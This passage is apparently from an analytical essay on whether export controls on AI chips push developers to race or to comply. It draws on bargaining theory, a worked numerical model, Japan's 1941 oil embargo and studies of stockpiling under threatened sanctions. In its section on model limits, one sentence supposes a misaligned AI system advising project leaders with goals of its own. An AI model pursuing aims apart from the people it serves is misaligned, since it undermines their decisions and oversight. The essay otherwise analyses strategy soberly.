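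Powell explains preemption in the same way. If striking first would improve a state's odds, each day it keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to start a war by itself. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of agreements both sides would keep, leaving less room for error in an already dangerous dispute.

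A threat can also be expensive to live with even if power never shifts. President Eisenhower wrote in a 1953 letter that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate mechanism, in which a state attacks because eliminating a threat looks cheaper than guarding against it forever. A government that had to maintain stockpiles and duplicate factories in case of a cutoff might similarly look for a way to end its exposure permanently.

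### A cutoff is a decision

In Powell's basic model of preventive war, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) object in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the investment might stay hidden, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence that it exists.

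A cutoff is also a government's choice, so a target that sees one announced may be able to deter it, as China tries to do by keeping the option of withholding gallium. An AI project's progress is much harder to see. A supplier that can't tell whether a rival is two months or two years from a breakthrough might cut off the rival's chips on suspicion alone, and a project that expected this would have reason to hurry even without a threat.

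*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) raises a different objection, that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Two states that stop fighting still have to trust each other afterwards. This objection is easier to answer for racing than for war, because a supplier can't take back a trained model by stopping shipments. But the project still needs chips to run the model, so finishing it reduces the project's dependence on the supplier without ending it.

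### Why racing is more likely than war

Powell's simplified condition also gives a rough idea of which kind of early action to expect. If a war would destroy half of everything at stake, *d*/(1 − *d*) equals one, so the chance of winning would have to fall from certain victory to certain defeat before attacking was better than waiting. A war between nuclear powers could easily be that destructive. If acting early would destroy only 2 percent of the value, a shift of just over two percentage points would be enough. Cancelling some projects and skipping some tests may well seem that small a loss to a developer, so a closing window should lead to racing in many disputes where it would never lead to war.

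Sources disagree on how much this reasoning reduces the risk of war over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state fighting a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Burdette and Demelash also think preventive war is unlikely, though they think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. By contrast, a forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

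The disagreement is largely about what leaders would expect AI to do. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no coalition could resist its holder. That would be close to the complete reversal of odds that could justify even a ruinous war. Leaders who expected only a faster economy and better weapons would have far less reason to fight, but could still have reason to race.

### A model of racing and complying

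A simple model shows how much assurance a project would need before giving up a race. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a supplier threatens to cut off a project's chips unless the project gives up a large training run. If the project races, it has a chance *p* of finishing before the cutoff binds. A hurried run that finishes has a risk *a* of causing an accident, which would do damage *D*. If there is no accident, the project wins a prize *V*. A race that fails is worth nothing. Racing is therefore worth

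*R* = *p*[(1 − *a*)*V* − *aD*].

If the project complies, there is a chance *q* that the supplier keeps its promise, in which case continued supply is worth *K*. A broken promise is worth nothing. Complying is therefore worth *qK*. (In the algebra for Truman's threat, *q* was the chance of being cut off in spite of complying, so a high *q* was bad news. Here it is good news.)

Let the prize be 100, the damage 50, the accident risk 0.2 and continued supply 60. A run that finishes in time is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 on average, so racing is worth 70*p* and complying is worth 60*q*.

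If the project has an even chance of finishing in time (*p* = 0.5), racing is worth 35, and the project complies only if it thinks the supplier is more than 58 percent likely to keep its promise (*q* > 0.58). If *p* is 0.2, racing is worth only 14, and the project complies if *q* is above 0.23. If *p* is 0.9, racing is worth 63, while even a perfectly reliable promise is worth only 60, so no assurance is enough. With these numbers, the same is true whenever *p* is above about 0.86.

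A supplier can also threaten an extra penalty *X*, such as blacklisting the project's suppliers and customers. If the penalty applies only if the project races and fails, racing is worth *R* − (1 − *p*)*X*. At even odds, a penalty of 40 reduces the value of racing from 35 to 15 and the threshold from 0.58 to 0.25.

But such a penalty implies a promise that a project that complies will escape it. If a supplier that breaks its word also imposes the penalty on a project that complied, complying is worth *qK* − (1 − *q*)*X*, and the threshold at even odds falls only to 0.55.

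| Chance of finishing in time (*p*) | Promise needed with no extra penalty | With a penalty of 40 on failed racers only | With a penalty of 40 that a broken promise also brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 0.23 | none | above 0.22 |
| 0.5 | above 0.58 | above 0.25 | above 0.55 |
| 0.9 | no promise is enough | above 0.98 | above 0.99 |

### What would make a project comply

How quickly the threat takes effect matters most in these numbers. If the cutoff would come quickly, the project has little chance of finishing before it and complies even with only modest faith in the supplier, whereas a slower cutoff encourages a sprint. If the run needs six months, for example, losing rented chips after 90 days would stop it halfway, but a ban on lithography machines would not restrict the project until long after the run had finished.

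The notice period counts as part of the delay before a cutoff. A supplier can shorten this window by giving less warning, but the project also needs that time to decide, negotiate and shut down the work in question. A cutoff with no warning gives the project no chance to comply. One way around this is for the supplier to make a conditional threat well before the project is ready to start the run, and to impose the penalty quickly if the run starts.

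A harsher penalty is a poor substitute for a faster cutoff. At a *p* of 0.9, a penalty of 40 on failed racers makes compliance possible only if the supplier is almost certain to keep its word. Lowering that required probability to 0.5 would take a penalty of 330, more than three times the value of the prize. The project expects to escape the penalty nine times out of ten, so the size of the penalty has little effect on its decision.

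The effect of a harsher penalty also depends on trust. If a project that complies faces the same penalty when the supplier breaks its promise, raising the penalty moves the level of trust needed for compliance towards *p*, the chance of finishing in time, but never below it. A project with an even chance of finishing in time won't comply, however severe the penalty, unless it thinks the supplier is at least as likely as not to keep its word. When the penalty is large, the project loses a great deal if either choice goes wrong, so it picks the one more likely to go right.

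In practice, a harsher threat may also reduce the trust it depends on, which is the assurance dilemma Pauly describes in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. A project with even odds of finishing and a *q* of 0.6 would comply without any extra penalty, because 0.6 is just above the threshold. If the supplier then prepares a penalty of 40 for failed racers, and the preparations convince the project that the supplier means to ruin it whatever it does, *q* might fall to 0.2. The penalty also lowers the threshold, but only to 0.25, so the project now races.

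Supply the project has already lost can't be used to bargain with. If earlier controls have reduced the value of continued supply from 60 to 20, a project with a 0.2 chance of finishing needs a *q* above 0.70 instead of 0.23, and one with even odds can't be persuaded at all. Chinese developers, who have faced American chip controls for years, may be closer to this case than to the original one. The November 2026 rule also offers them hardly any terms to accept, so their *q* is close to zero and they have little reason to give up any race they expect to be worth running.

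Overconfidence favours racing. Suppose the project believes it has a 0.6 chance of finishing when the true figure is 0.3, and the supplier has an even chance of keeping its promise. Complying is worth 30 and racing is worth 21, but the project thinks racing is worth 42, so it races. False optimism is the one condition on Van Evera's list that he thinks is still common. He means optimism about winning wars, but engineers can also underestimate how long a difficult training run will take, especially if their superiors want to hear that it will be ready in time.

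Fear of an accident has the opposite effect. If the project thinks hurrying raises the accident risk from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold at even odds falls from 0.58 to 0.33. If it puts the damage at 400 instead of 50, racing is not worthwhile, whatever the deadline. But *D* includes only the harm the decision-makers care about, so a company that expects others to bear most of the harm from an accident will race when a government responsible for the victims might not.

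### What the model leaves out

The project in the model has no rivals, but a real project's competitors affect both the prize and the value of continued supply. Steady access to chips is worth less if another developer wins while the project holds back. Models of races between developers include this effect. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two states have more room to pause when both are moderately unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence than when they are confident that it is possible.

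The model also treats compliance as all or nothing. If the supplier is unlikely to notice, partial compliance, like Iran's in 2003, may serve the project better than either racing openly or complying fully. A project with little chance of finishing in time could also choose something worse than racing, such as having its government retaliate against the supplier. Threatening a cutoff that would take effect soon enough to deter a sprint therefore won't always produce restraint.

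The project also doesn't know exactly when the cutoff will take effect. Suppose it is equally likely to come early, leaving a 0.1 chance of finishing, or late, leaving a 0.9 chance. The average is 0.5, so racing is worth 35. If *q* is 0.7, complying is worth 42, and a project that had to choose once and for all would comply. But suppose the project can start the run at no cost, and can still abandon it and accept the supplier's offer if the early date is confirmed. Starting then gives it an even chance of a race worth 63 or a settlement worth 42, for an average of 52.5, which is better than complying immediately. A supplier that keeps extending its deadlines therefore gives the project a reason to start the run before it knows the real date.

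Finally, a project's leaders may not share its interests. Powell describes a government that goes to war because victory would improve the ruling faction's chances of staying in power, although the country as a whole would do better to settle. Its domestic opponents would gain by promising the faction a good life out of office in return for peace, but they couldn't be trusted to keep the promise. The heads of an AI project could face the same temptation if they expected to lose their jobs after accepting a limit on training. They might race even when the company would do better to comply, and the supplier could not change their minds by offering the company more chips. A misaligned AI system advising them might care about neither the company nor their jobs, so it would weigh the choice differently.

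## What states did when their supplies were about to be cut

In 1941 Japan's leaders faced much the same choice as the project in the race-or-comply model, with oil in place of chips. They could give up the conduct that the United States objected to and hope that supplies would resume, or they could go to war while they still had oil. They chose war, but other governments have complied or waited under similar threats.

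### Japan's dependence on American oil

According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and at least three-quarters of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient source large enough to meet its needs was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

Japanese officers had worried about this kind of dependence since the First World War. The historian Michael Barnhart explains in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today* that Japanese army studies blamed Germany's defeat on its need for imports that the British navy could stop. The army therefore sought an empire that contained the materials Japan needed. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, but the war in China used up the resources the army was trying to secure.

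The United States restricted exports to Japan in stages. In July 1940 it banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some grades of steel and scrap. It added all scrap iron in September, iron ore and steel in December, and copper in January 1941, but still allowed sales of ordinary oil. ChinaTalk's host compares the officials' arguments over which grades of gasoline to sell with today's arguments over which generation of chip technology Huawei may use.

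With each ban, Japan had more reason to expect that oil would be next, and it stockpiled critical materials. Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Planning Board, which coordinated Japan's war economy, put the extra purchases since late 1940 at 660 million yen (Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*). The purchases fell short of what Japan needed, which the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) attributes to a lack of gold, ships and storage. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 then closed the overland route for German goods.

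### A limited freeze becomes a full embargo

Japan's talks with the Dutch East Indies about oil broke down on 18 June 1941. On 2 July an Imperial Conference, where civilian and military leaders presented policy to the Emperor, approved moving troops into southern French Indochina and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar study in a US Army series on Japan's war, one aim of the move was to frighten the Dutch into selling oil.

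President Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Japanese buyers now needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend their frozen dollars. Roosevelt called the freeze a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could jerk from time to time. He meant to let some oil through, because he thought a complete embargo would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies.

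But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury had wanted harsher sanctions for years, and their departments refused every application. Roosevelt discovered in August that no oil was leaving, and he let the policy stand. The policy, together with similar British and Dutch measures, eliminated between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

Record thinks the officials went further than Roosevelt had intended. Lehmann (2009) concludes instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of American policy since the First World War. Japan's leaders could not have known which was true, and would have run short of oil either way.

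American officials did not expect the embargo to lead to war with the United States. Acheson said before Pearl Harbor that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Barnhart says most of the State Department had thought the same since 1931.

### How a two-year stockpile produced a four-month deadline

Japan had about 8.4 million tons of oil stockpiled at home. Record estimates that this would last 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, which implies roughly 350,000 to 470,000 tons a month, but a war would use more. In late October the Planning Board worked out what would happen if Japan went to war in December and captured the southern oil fields within four or five months. The figures below are in millions of tons, with consumption calculated from the other columns.

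| Year of war | Stock at start | Oil from captured fields | Consumption | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

At the rates of use Japan's planners expected in wartime, the oil stockpile alone would have lasted about 16 months. Even with oil from captured fields, Japan would have ended the second year with only 11 days' supply. If Japan put off the war until March, the planners expected oil to run out by the middle of the second year of fighting. Japan therefore had only a few months to choose war, even though its stock might have lasted two years in peacetime.

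Japan's military had other reasons to hurry. Its navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage in 1941, and its planners expected that to fall to 50 percent by 1943 and 30 percent by 1944. The army wanted to finish its southern campaign by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked in the spring. The United States was also sending bombers to the Philippines as a deterrent, which made an early strike more attractive.

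Japan's leaders used these calculations to set the timetable for diplomacy. On 6 September an Imperial Conference resolved that Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" if negotiations showed no prospect of success by early October (translated in *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*). According to *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton's history for the US Army, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye apparently did not regard this as a decision to fight, but War Minister Hideki Tojo did.

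On 24 September the army and navy chiefs demanded a final choice by 15 October. Konoye asked for more time, but Tojo refused because an agreement would have required Japan to withdraw troops from China. Konoye resigned and Tojo replaced him.

Another Imperial Conference, on 5 November, decided to start the war in early December unless talks succeeded by the end of November. Japan first offered to withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace settlement there. It then proposed a smaller bargain, in which it would leave southern Indochina and the United States would sell it oil and stop obstructing its efforts to settle the war in China. The American reply of 26 November called for complete withdrawal from China and Indochina.

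Konoye asked Tojo, his successor as prime minister, why Japan couldn't continue "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo replied that the result would be "gradual impoverishment". The Emperor's advisers approved war on 1 December, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six days later. The fleet had orders to turn back if the Americans accepted Japan's terms.

Japan's government debated the decision to go to war for months. Record counts 56 lower-level meetings on the question between April and December, and quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's description of "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Nobutaka Ike translated the conference records in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but they hoped that the United States would settle for a compromise rather than fight its way across the Pacific.

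### Did the embargo cause the war?

Bruce Russett, another political scientist whom Record quotes, believed that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo. The timing gives this view some support, since the Japanese navy had doubted that war was wise and used the shrinking oil supply as its main argument for acting quickly.

But Japan had decided before the embargo to move south, and Admiral Yamamoto had begun planning the Pearl Harbor attack in January. Barnhart's book *Japan Prepares for Total War* concludes, according to a summary from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, that rivalry between the army and navy did far more to bring about the war than economic conditions or American pressure.

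The U.S. oil embargo probably affected the timing of the war more than Japan's ambitions. Japan already wanted an empire that would free it from foreign suppliers. While oil still arrived, its leaders could put off choosing between that empire and peace with the United States. After July 1941, each month of delay made the empire harder to win.

Japan also had little reason to think giving way would help. A paper prepared for the September conference predicted that the United States would respond to concessions by demanding "more and more". American military leaders favoured a temporary agreement, partly to gain time to strengthen the Philippines. Roosevelt dropped the idea after China objected and Secretary of State Cordell Hull judged that Japan was unlikely to accept. Such an agreement might not have lasted, particularly as American forces would have used the time to prepare, but without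 one Japan had to choose between war and abandoning most of its conquests.

Morton argues that Japan's main mistake was to attack the United States at all. Japan wanted British and Dutch territory, and Congress might have refused to fight for European colonies. Japan's navy assumed that the United States would fight anyway, so it decided to strike first. A government facing a cutoff can therefore misjudge whom it has to fight as well as how soon it must act.

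### Italy and the oil sanction that never came

Six years earlier, Italy had responded differently to a threat to its oil. It invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and in November the League of Nations restricted trade with Italy and banned loans to it. The sanctions left out oil, which Italy's army needed and Italy produced little of. League members spent months discussing whether to add it.

Mussolini warned that an oil sanction would mean war. Britain and France did not want to lose Italy as a possible ally against Germany, and they put off the decision. The United States was not a member of the League, so its companies could have kept selling oil even if the League had imposed the sanction. Italy bought extra oil and continued its campaign. Its troops captured the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions that summer.

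Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil sanction would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week, according to Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt. This was surely an exaggeration. The League's experts expected a complete embargo to take about three and a half months to work, and only if the United States limited its sales. Even an embargo that slow could have disrupted the campaign, which lasted seven months.

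Italy, unlike Japan, could escape the threat by reaching its goal before a cutoff took effect. In the terms of the race-or-comply model, it had a good chance of doing so, and the League improved that chance by delaying. The threat also gave Mussolini time to make one of his own. It's hard to say how much the prospect of an oil sanction hurried the campaign, because he had other reasons to want a quick victory.

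### Fear of blockade

In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that threats to cut off supplies helped to bring about the Second World War. Leaders who remembered the Allied blockade of 1914–18 feared that another could destroy their countries, a fear Mulder calls "blockade-phobia". According to a review published by the CIA, he claims that Germany, Italy and Japan tried to protect themselves by seizing territory rich in raw materials.

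The sanctions on Italy made this fear worse. Mussolini announced a programme of self-sufficiency in March 1936, while the sanctions were still in force. Later that year, Germany began a four-year plan to produce more of its own fuel and rubber. In *The Economic Weapon*, an essay on Mulder's book, Tooze likewise argues that liberal governments' ambitious plans for economic warfare encouraged nationalist governments to seek self-sufficiency.

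Mulder's critics have mostly questioned his economics. Rhode, in *Book Review*, thinks Mulder understates how badly the wartime blockade affected food supplies in Germany and its allies. If Rhode is right, the fear of another blockade was better founded than Mulder suggests, which would strengthen this part of his argument.

A bigger difficulty is that plans for conquest may have caused the fear of a cutoff, rather than the reverse. A government that already intends to conquer its neighbours has good reason to expect sanctions and prepare for them. Hitler was calling for German expansion into eastern Europe in the 1920s, long before the League imposed sanctions on Italy. Fear of blockade may therefore better explain which territories the aggressors wanted first, and when they moved, than why they wanted an empire.

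The same fear also restrained some governments. Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* notes that Mulder's successful cases, such as Yugoslavia and Greece in the 1920s, involved fairly weak countries. None of them could realistically have become self-sufficient through conquest.

### Expecting trade to end

In his trade expectations theory, set out most fully in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*, Dale Copeland argues that trade can make war less or more likely, depending on whether the dependent country expects trade to continue. Either the liberal or the realist view can therefore be right. Liberals argue that trade makes war less likely because both sides profit from it, while realists reply that dependence makes a country vulnerable and gives it a reason to seize what it needs.

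A simplified version of the theory shows why. Let *G* be what a country gains if trade continues, *L* what it loses if trade stops, and *t* the chance that it continues. Relying on trade is then worth

*tG* − (1 − *t*)*L*.

Suppose that a country gains 10 if trade continues (*G*), loses 30 if it is cut off (*L*) and values war at −5. If it thinks trade is 90 percent likely to continue, relying on trade is worth 6, so it prefers peace. At 50 percent, relying on trade is worth −10, so it prefers war. The two options are equal at 62.5 percent. If the country were less dependent on trade and would lose only 10 from a cutoff, it would prefer peace as long as it thought trade was more than 25 percent likely to continue.

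These expectations can change even if no supply stops. Copeland describes a spiral in which a country worried about its supplies expands to secure them, its trading partners respond with restrictions, and the restrictions confirm the original fear. Japan's move into Indochina and the American freeze of Japanese assets fit this pattern closely.

Monteiro and Debs object that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause a preventive war are extremely rare. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary differences in growth cause wars, but a cutoff can be unusually sudden, as when Japan lost most of its foreign trade within weeks. Monteiro and Debs also quote A. F. K. Organski's observation that the weaker side has started almost all of the major wars in recent history, and a project losing its compute would be on the weaker side too.

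### Windows that states left alone

Many governments have let a closing window of opportunity pass, but they are easier to overlook than Japan, which went to war. Richard Ned Lebow concluded in a 1984 article that states seldom act on such windows. One of the clearest examples is the American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949. The United States could have attacked the Soviet Union before the Soviets built a bomb, but *Historical Trends on Preemption* reports that preventive war was never seriously considered. It suggests that the most important reason was moral aversion to starting a war.

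Dan Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* counted preemptive wars, which begin because one side expects the other to attack soon. He found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies about 29 percent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars as preemptive or preventive. Most of the gap probably comes from Reiter's narrower definition, which leaves out wars like Japan's, in which the attacker mainly feared a slower decline.

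Neither count shows how often a closing window leads to war, because both include only wars and leave out windows that closed without one. Lebow's approach comes closer, although nobody has a complete list of closing windows.

Threats to supplies have also ended peacefully. Mulder told the Hoover Institution that in 1940 Britain and the United States used the threat of sanctions and interrupted oil supplies to persuade Spain not to join the Axis. The oil threat was only one of several reasons Spain did not join, because the country was exhausted after its civil war, and Franco and Hitler could not agree on what Spain would receive for fighting. Still, Franco could easily meet the demand to stay out of the war.

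In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut production and stopped shipments to the United States because of its support for Israel in that month's war. American officials discussed seizing oil fields in the Persian Gulf. Instead, they helped negotiate a separation of Israeli and Egyptian forces, and the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. Americans paid far more for oil and queued for petrol, but the country still had its own wells, and oil companies redirected supplies from elsewhere.

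Japan had no such cushion, since it still imported almost all its oil, much of it from the Middle East. In November 1973 it called on Israel to withdraw from the territory it had occupied in 1967, and by the end of the year the Arab producers were treating Japan as a friendly country. The comparison with 1941 is far from exact, because the Japan of 1973 was a democracy under American military protection, with no army in China. Conceding also required Japan to give up much less than it would have in 1941.

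### From oil to chips

| Case | What the supplier wanted | Other sources of oil | Could force secure the supply? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | Too few | Yes, in the Dutch East Indies | War |
| Italy, 1935–36 | An end to the invasion of Ethiopia | American companies | No | Finished the invasion |
| Spain, 1940 | Staying out of the war | Few | No | Stayed out |
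| United States, 1973–74 | Less support for Israel | Its own wells and non-Arab producers | Possibly | Waited and negotiated |
| Japan, 1973 | Support for the Arab position | Few | No | Complied |

Five cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but how much each country was told to give up stands out. Countries that had to change a policy or stay out of a war mostly did so. Japan in 1941 would have had to give up gains that its leaders regarded as essential to being a great power. A government that sees advanced AI in the same way may treat a limit on its leading project as Japan treated the demand to leave China. A company facing a limit on one of several products is closer to Japan in 1973.

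Conquest is less promising for chips than it was for oil. Japan expected captured wells to produce 850,000 tons in the first year. An army that captured a chip factory in Taiwan would still need foreign machines, spare parts and engineers who were willing to work for it. This makes a government less likely to respond as Japan did, though it could still attack to deny the factory to a rival.

Chips also last longer than oil. Tojo could warn that Japan's ships would stop moving within two years, but a project that owns its chips would mainly fear falling behind, which Japan's navy also feared. A project that rents its chips is in a worse position than Japan was, because it has no stockpile.

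The way Washington applied the freeze may be relevant too, because the American chip rule of November 2026 also works through licences. The officials who handle applications could make the rule much harsher or milder than the president intends, so a project would take a risk by assuming that a limited restriction will stay limited.

Japan went to war less than five months after the freeze, with more than a year's supply of oil left. Its planners had counted backwards from the date when they would no longer have enough to fight. An AI project could reason the same way. If it will lose access to chips in a year and the training run takes nine months, it has three months to decide whether to start, so any rush would begin long before the supply runs out.

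## Why announcing a limit in advance can cause a rush

A company that expects to lose its supply of chips can work out whether to buy early. Suppose an AI chip costs 100 today. In a year it will be worth 70 to the company if supply continues, because newer chips will have come out, and 200 if a cutoff has made chips impossible to get. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff, a chip bought now will be worth 70 + 130*p* on average. That is more than the price if *p* is above 30/130, or about 23 percent.

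An announcement can make a cutoff seem likely enough that a buyer stockpiles while every supplier is still shipping. A company that thought in October that a cutoff was 10 percent likely would wait. If an official statement in November raised the company's estimate to 50 percent, it would buy as many chips as it could use or store.

### What is worth storing

The threshold depends heavily on how fast the goods lose value. The purchases below all cost 100, and the values are invented.

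| Purchase | Worth in a year if supply continues | Worth in a year after a cutoff | Buying early pays if the chance of a cutoff is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 70 | 200 | 23% |
| AI chip that dates faster | 40 | 200 | 38% |
| AI chip that dates faster and is less useful even when scarce | 40 | 150 | 55% |
| Chipmaking machine | 95 | 200 | 5% |
| Refined metal | 99 | 200 | 1% |

Because processors become obsolete and gallium does not, a chipmaker should stockpile gallium on a rumour of a cutoff, but an AI developer needs a stronger reason to stockpile processors. Obsolescence still gives a supplier less protection against stockpiling than it first appears, because a cutoff usually blocks newer chips too, and last year's model may remain the best the buyer can get.

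Buyers also choose when to buy. A chip that loses 30 percent of its value in a year loses only about 3 percent in a month. A company that waits until a month before the deadline risks losing about 3 instead of 30, so even a 3 percent chance of a cutoff makes the purchase worthwhile. A firm date therefore tends to bunch orders just before it, although buyers who fear that the factories won't keep up will order sooner. The rush also raises prices, which partly limits it. If the chip in the first row cost 120 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 23 to 38 percent.

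A developer that rents its chips has nothing to store, so the same incentive leads it to start its training run early.

### Trade under the threat of sanctions

*The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) compares threatened and imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009. It uses a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries would normally trade, mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Imposed sanctions reduced trade between the sanctioning and target countries, but threats increased it. The same was true of trade in food and medicine. Afesorgbor suggests, as a possible explanation, that firms on both sides stockpiled before the sanctions arrived.

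Allen's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Winning the War*, covers 180 countries from 1950 to 2005. Allen found that when an exporting country threatened sanctions, its sales to the target rose by 43 percent. When an importing country threatened to stop buying, trade did not change significantly. This pattern is consistent with targets stockpiling goods they might lose access to.

Other results in the dissertation fit stockpiling less well. The target's purchases from its main suppliers outside the dispute rose by 42 percent, which looks more like a search for substitutes. Sanctions that exporters actually imposed had no significant effect on their sales to the target, so it is unclear what buyers had to fear. Allen also counts zero trade as one dollar to take logarithms, which turns a small new trade flow into an enormous percentage increase. The 43 percent figure is therefore a poor guide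 to how much buyers stored.

Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States decided each year whether to renew the low tariffs on Chinese goods. According to *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, monthly imports rose before the vote and fell after renewal, and the rise was larger for goods that were easier to store. Importers behaved as though the chance of losing the low tariffs was only about 3.2 percent a year. This small risk was apparently enough to cause stockpiling because holding goods for a few weeks cost little compared with the tariff importers might avoid.

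Two studies found the opposite of a rush. *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) reports that trade falls before sanctions officially begin. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) examines Russian customs records after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Eight governments and the European Union imposed 87 percent of their import sanctions, counted by product and country of origin, in the first two months. These governments and the EU promised more if the war went on, and imposed further sanctions in later waves.

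Imports covered by those later waves fell many months before the sanctions took effect. Imports that were never sanctioned also fell if another country had already sanctioned the same product. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the later waves cost Russia almost $36 billion of imports over 2022 and 2023, equal to about a month and a half of its pre-war imports. Two-thirds of that loss came from goods that were only under threat of sanctions.

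A likely reason for the difference is that buyers can rush to stock up only if sellers are willing to supply them. Many Western firms wanted to leave Russia anyway, and a firm that expects a ban has little reason to take new orders it may be unable to fill. Russian buyers did prepare, by routing more of the threatened products through countries such as China and Turkey before the sanctions began. If a chip cutoff is announced, a chipmaker that stands to lose a large market will probably hurry its deliveries, but a data centre that fears American penalties may drop its Chinese customers early.

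### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Landowners in North Carolina faced a similar choice over the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pines. The Endangered Species Act forbids owners to damage the habitat of woodpeckers on their land, but an owner whose land has none yet may cut the trees freely. In a 1996 guide for developers, the National Association of Home Builders called keeping land unfit for protected species the "scorched earth" technique.

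Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, model the decision. Let γ be the chance that the birds move in, δ the chance that officials find them if they do, *L* what the owner would then lose, and *C* the cost of cutting the trees too young. The owner should cut early when

γδ*L* > *C*.

The chip calculation has the same form. The chance of a cutoff replaces γδ, the 130 that a cutoff would add to the chip's value replaces *L*, and the 30 lost to obsolescence replaces *C*.

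Lueck and Michael tested the model with government surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots between 1984 and 1990, counting the woodpecker colonies near each plot. Owners with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44 percent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during that period. The chance was 51 percent for owners with 171 colonies nearby, the average for the area where the birds were most common. Trees were also harvested about three years younger on average in areas with many colonies than in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think the difference more likely reflects a few owners cutting decades early than every owner cutting slightly early.

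The effect is modest, and it was not statistically significant when the count included only colonies within five miles. Early cutting still removed enough forest for an estimated 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies, when the main population in the state had 371. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut.

These owners were responding to a standing risk, but official notice can produce a much faster reaction. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes how residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, cut down mature pines after the wildlife agency told them it was mapping habitat. In 1999, after the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they usually did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

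The rush to cut timber did not last. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the agency had drafted guidelines that roughly halved the forest an owner had to keep for each colony. In 1995 it also began promising owners that if they protected their existing birds, it would not restrict them further if more arrived. Either change would have weakened the motive to cut early, but the timing alone cannot show that these changes ended the rush.

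### The green paradox

Fossil-fuel owners may also sell faster when they expect a limit, which the economist Hans-Werner Sinn calls the green paradox. A policy that will reduce future demand for oil or coal gives owners a reason to extract more of it now, which speeds up warming (Sinn 2015, *The Green Paradox*). In this case the sellers rush because the limit falls on their future market.

The gradual policies that governments usually prefer can cause the worst rush. Sinn (2007), in *Public Policies against Global Warming*, warns against carbon taxes that rise over time as a share of the price, and favours measures such as emissions trading and a constant tax on each unit of carbon. Under a constant tax, a fuel owner saves nothing by selling sooner.

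The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the theoretical case for it. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf tested it in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (2014), using the American Acid Rain Program, which became law in 1990 and began to limit power plants' sulphur emissions in 1995. Coal prices fell between those years, as the theory predicts, and plants may have burned somewhat more coal. But they did not burn more of the high-sulphur coal that the programme would penalise most. Existing contracts and other regulations can make it hard for buyers and sellers to hurry.

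### The nuclear tests of 1958

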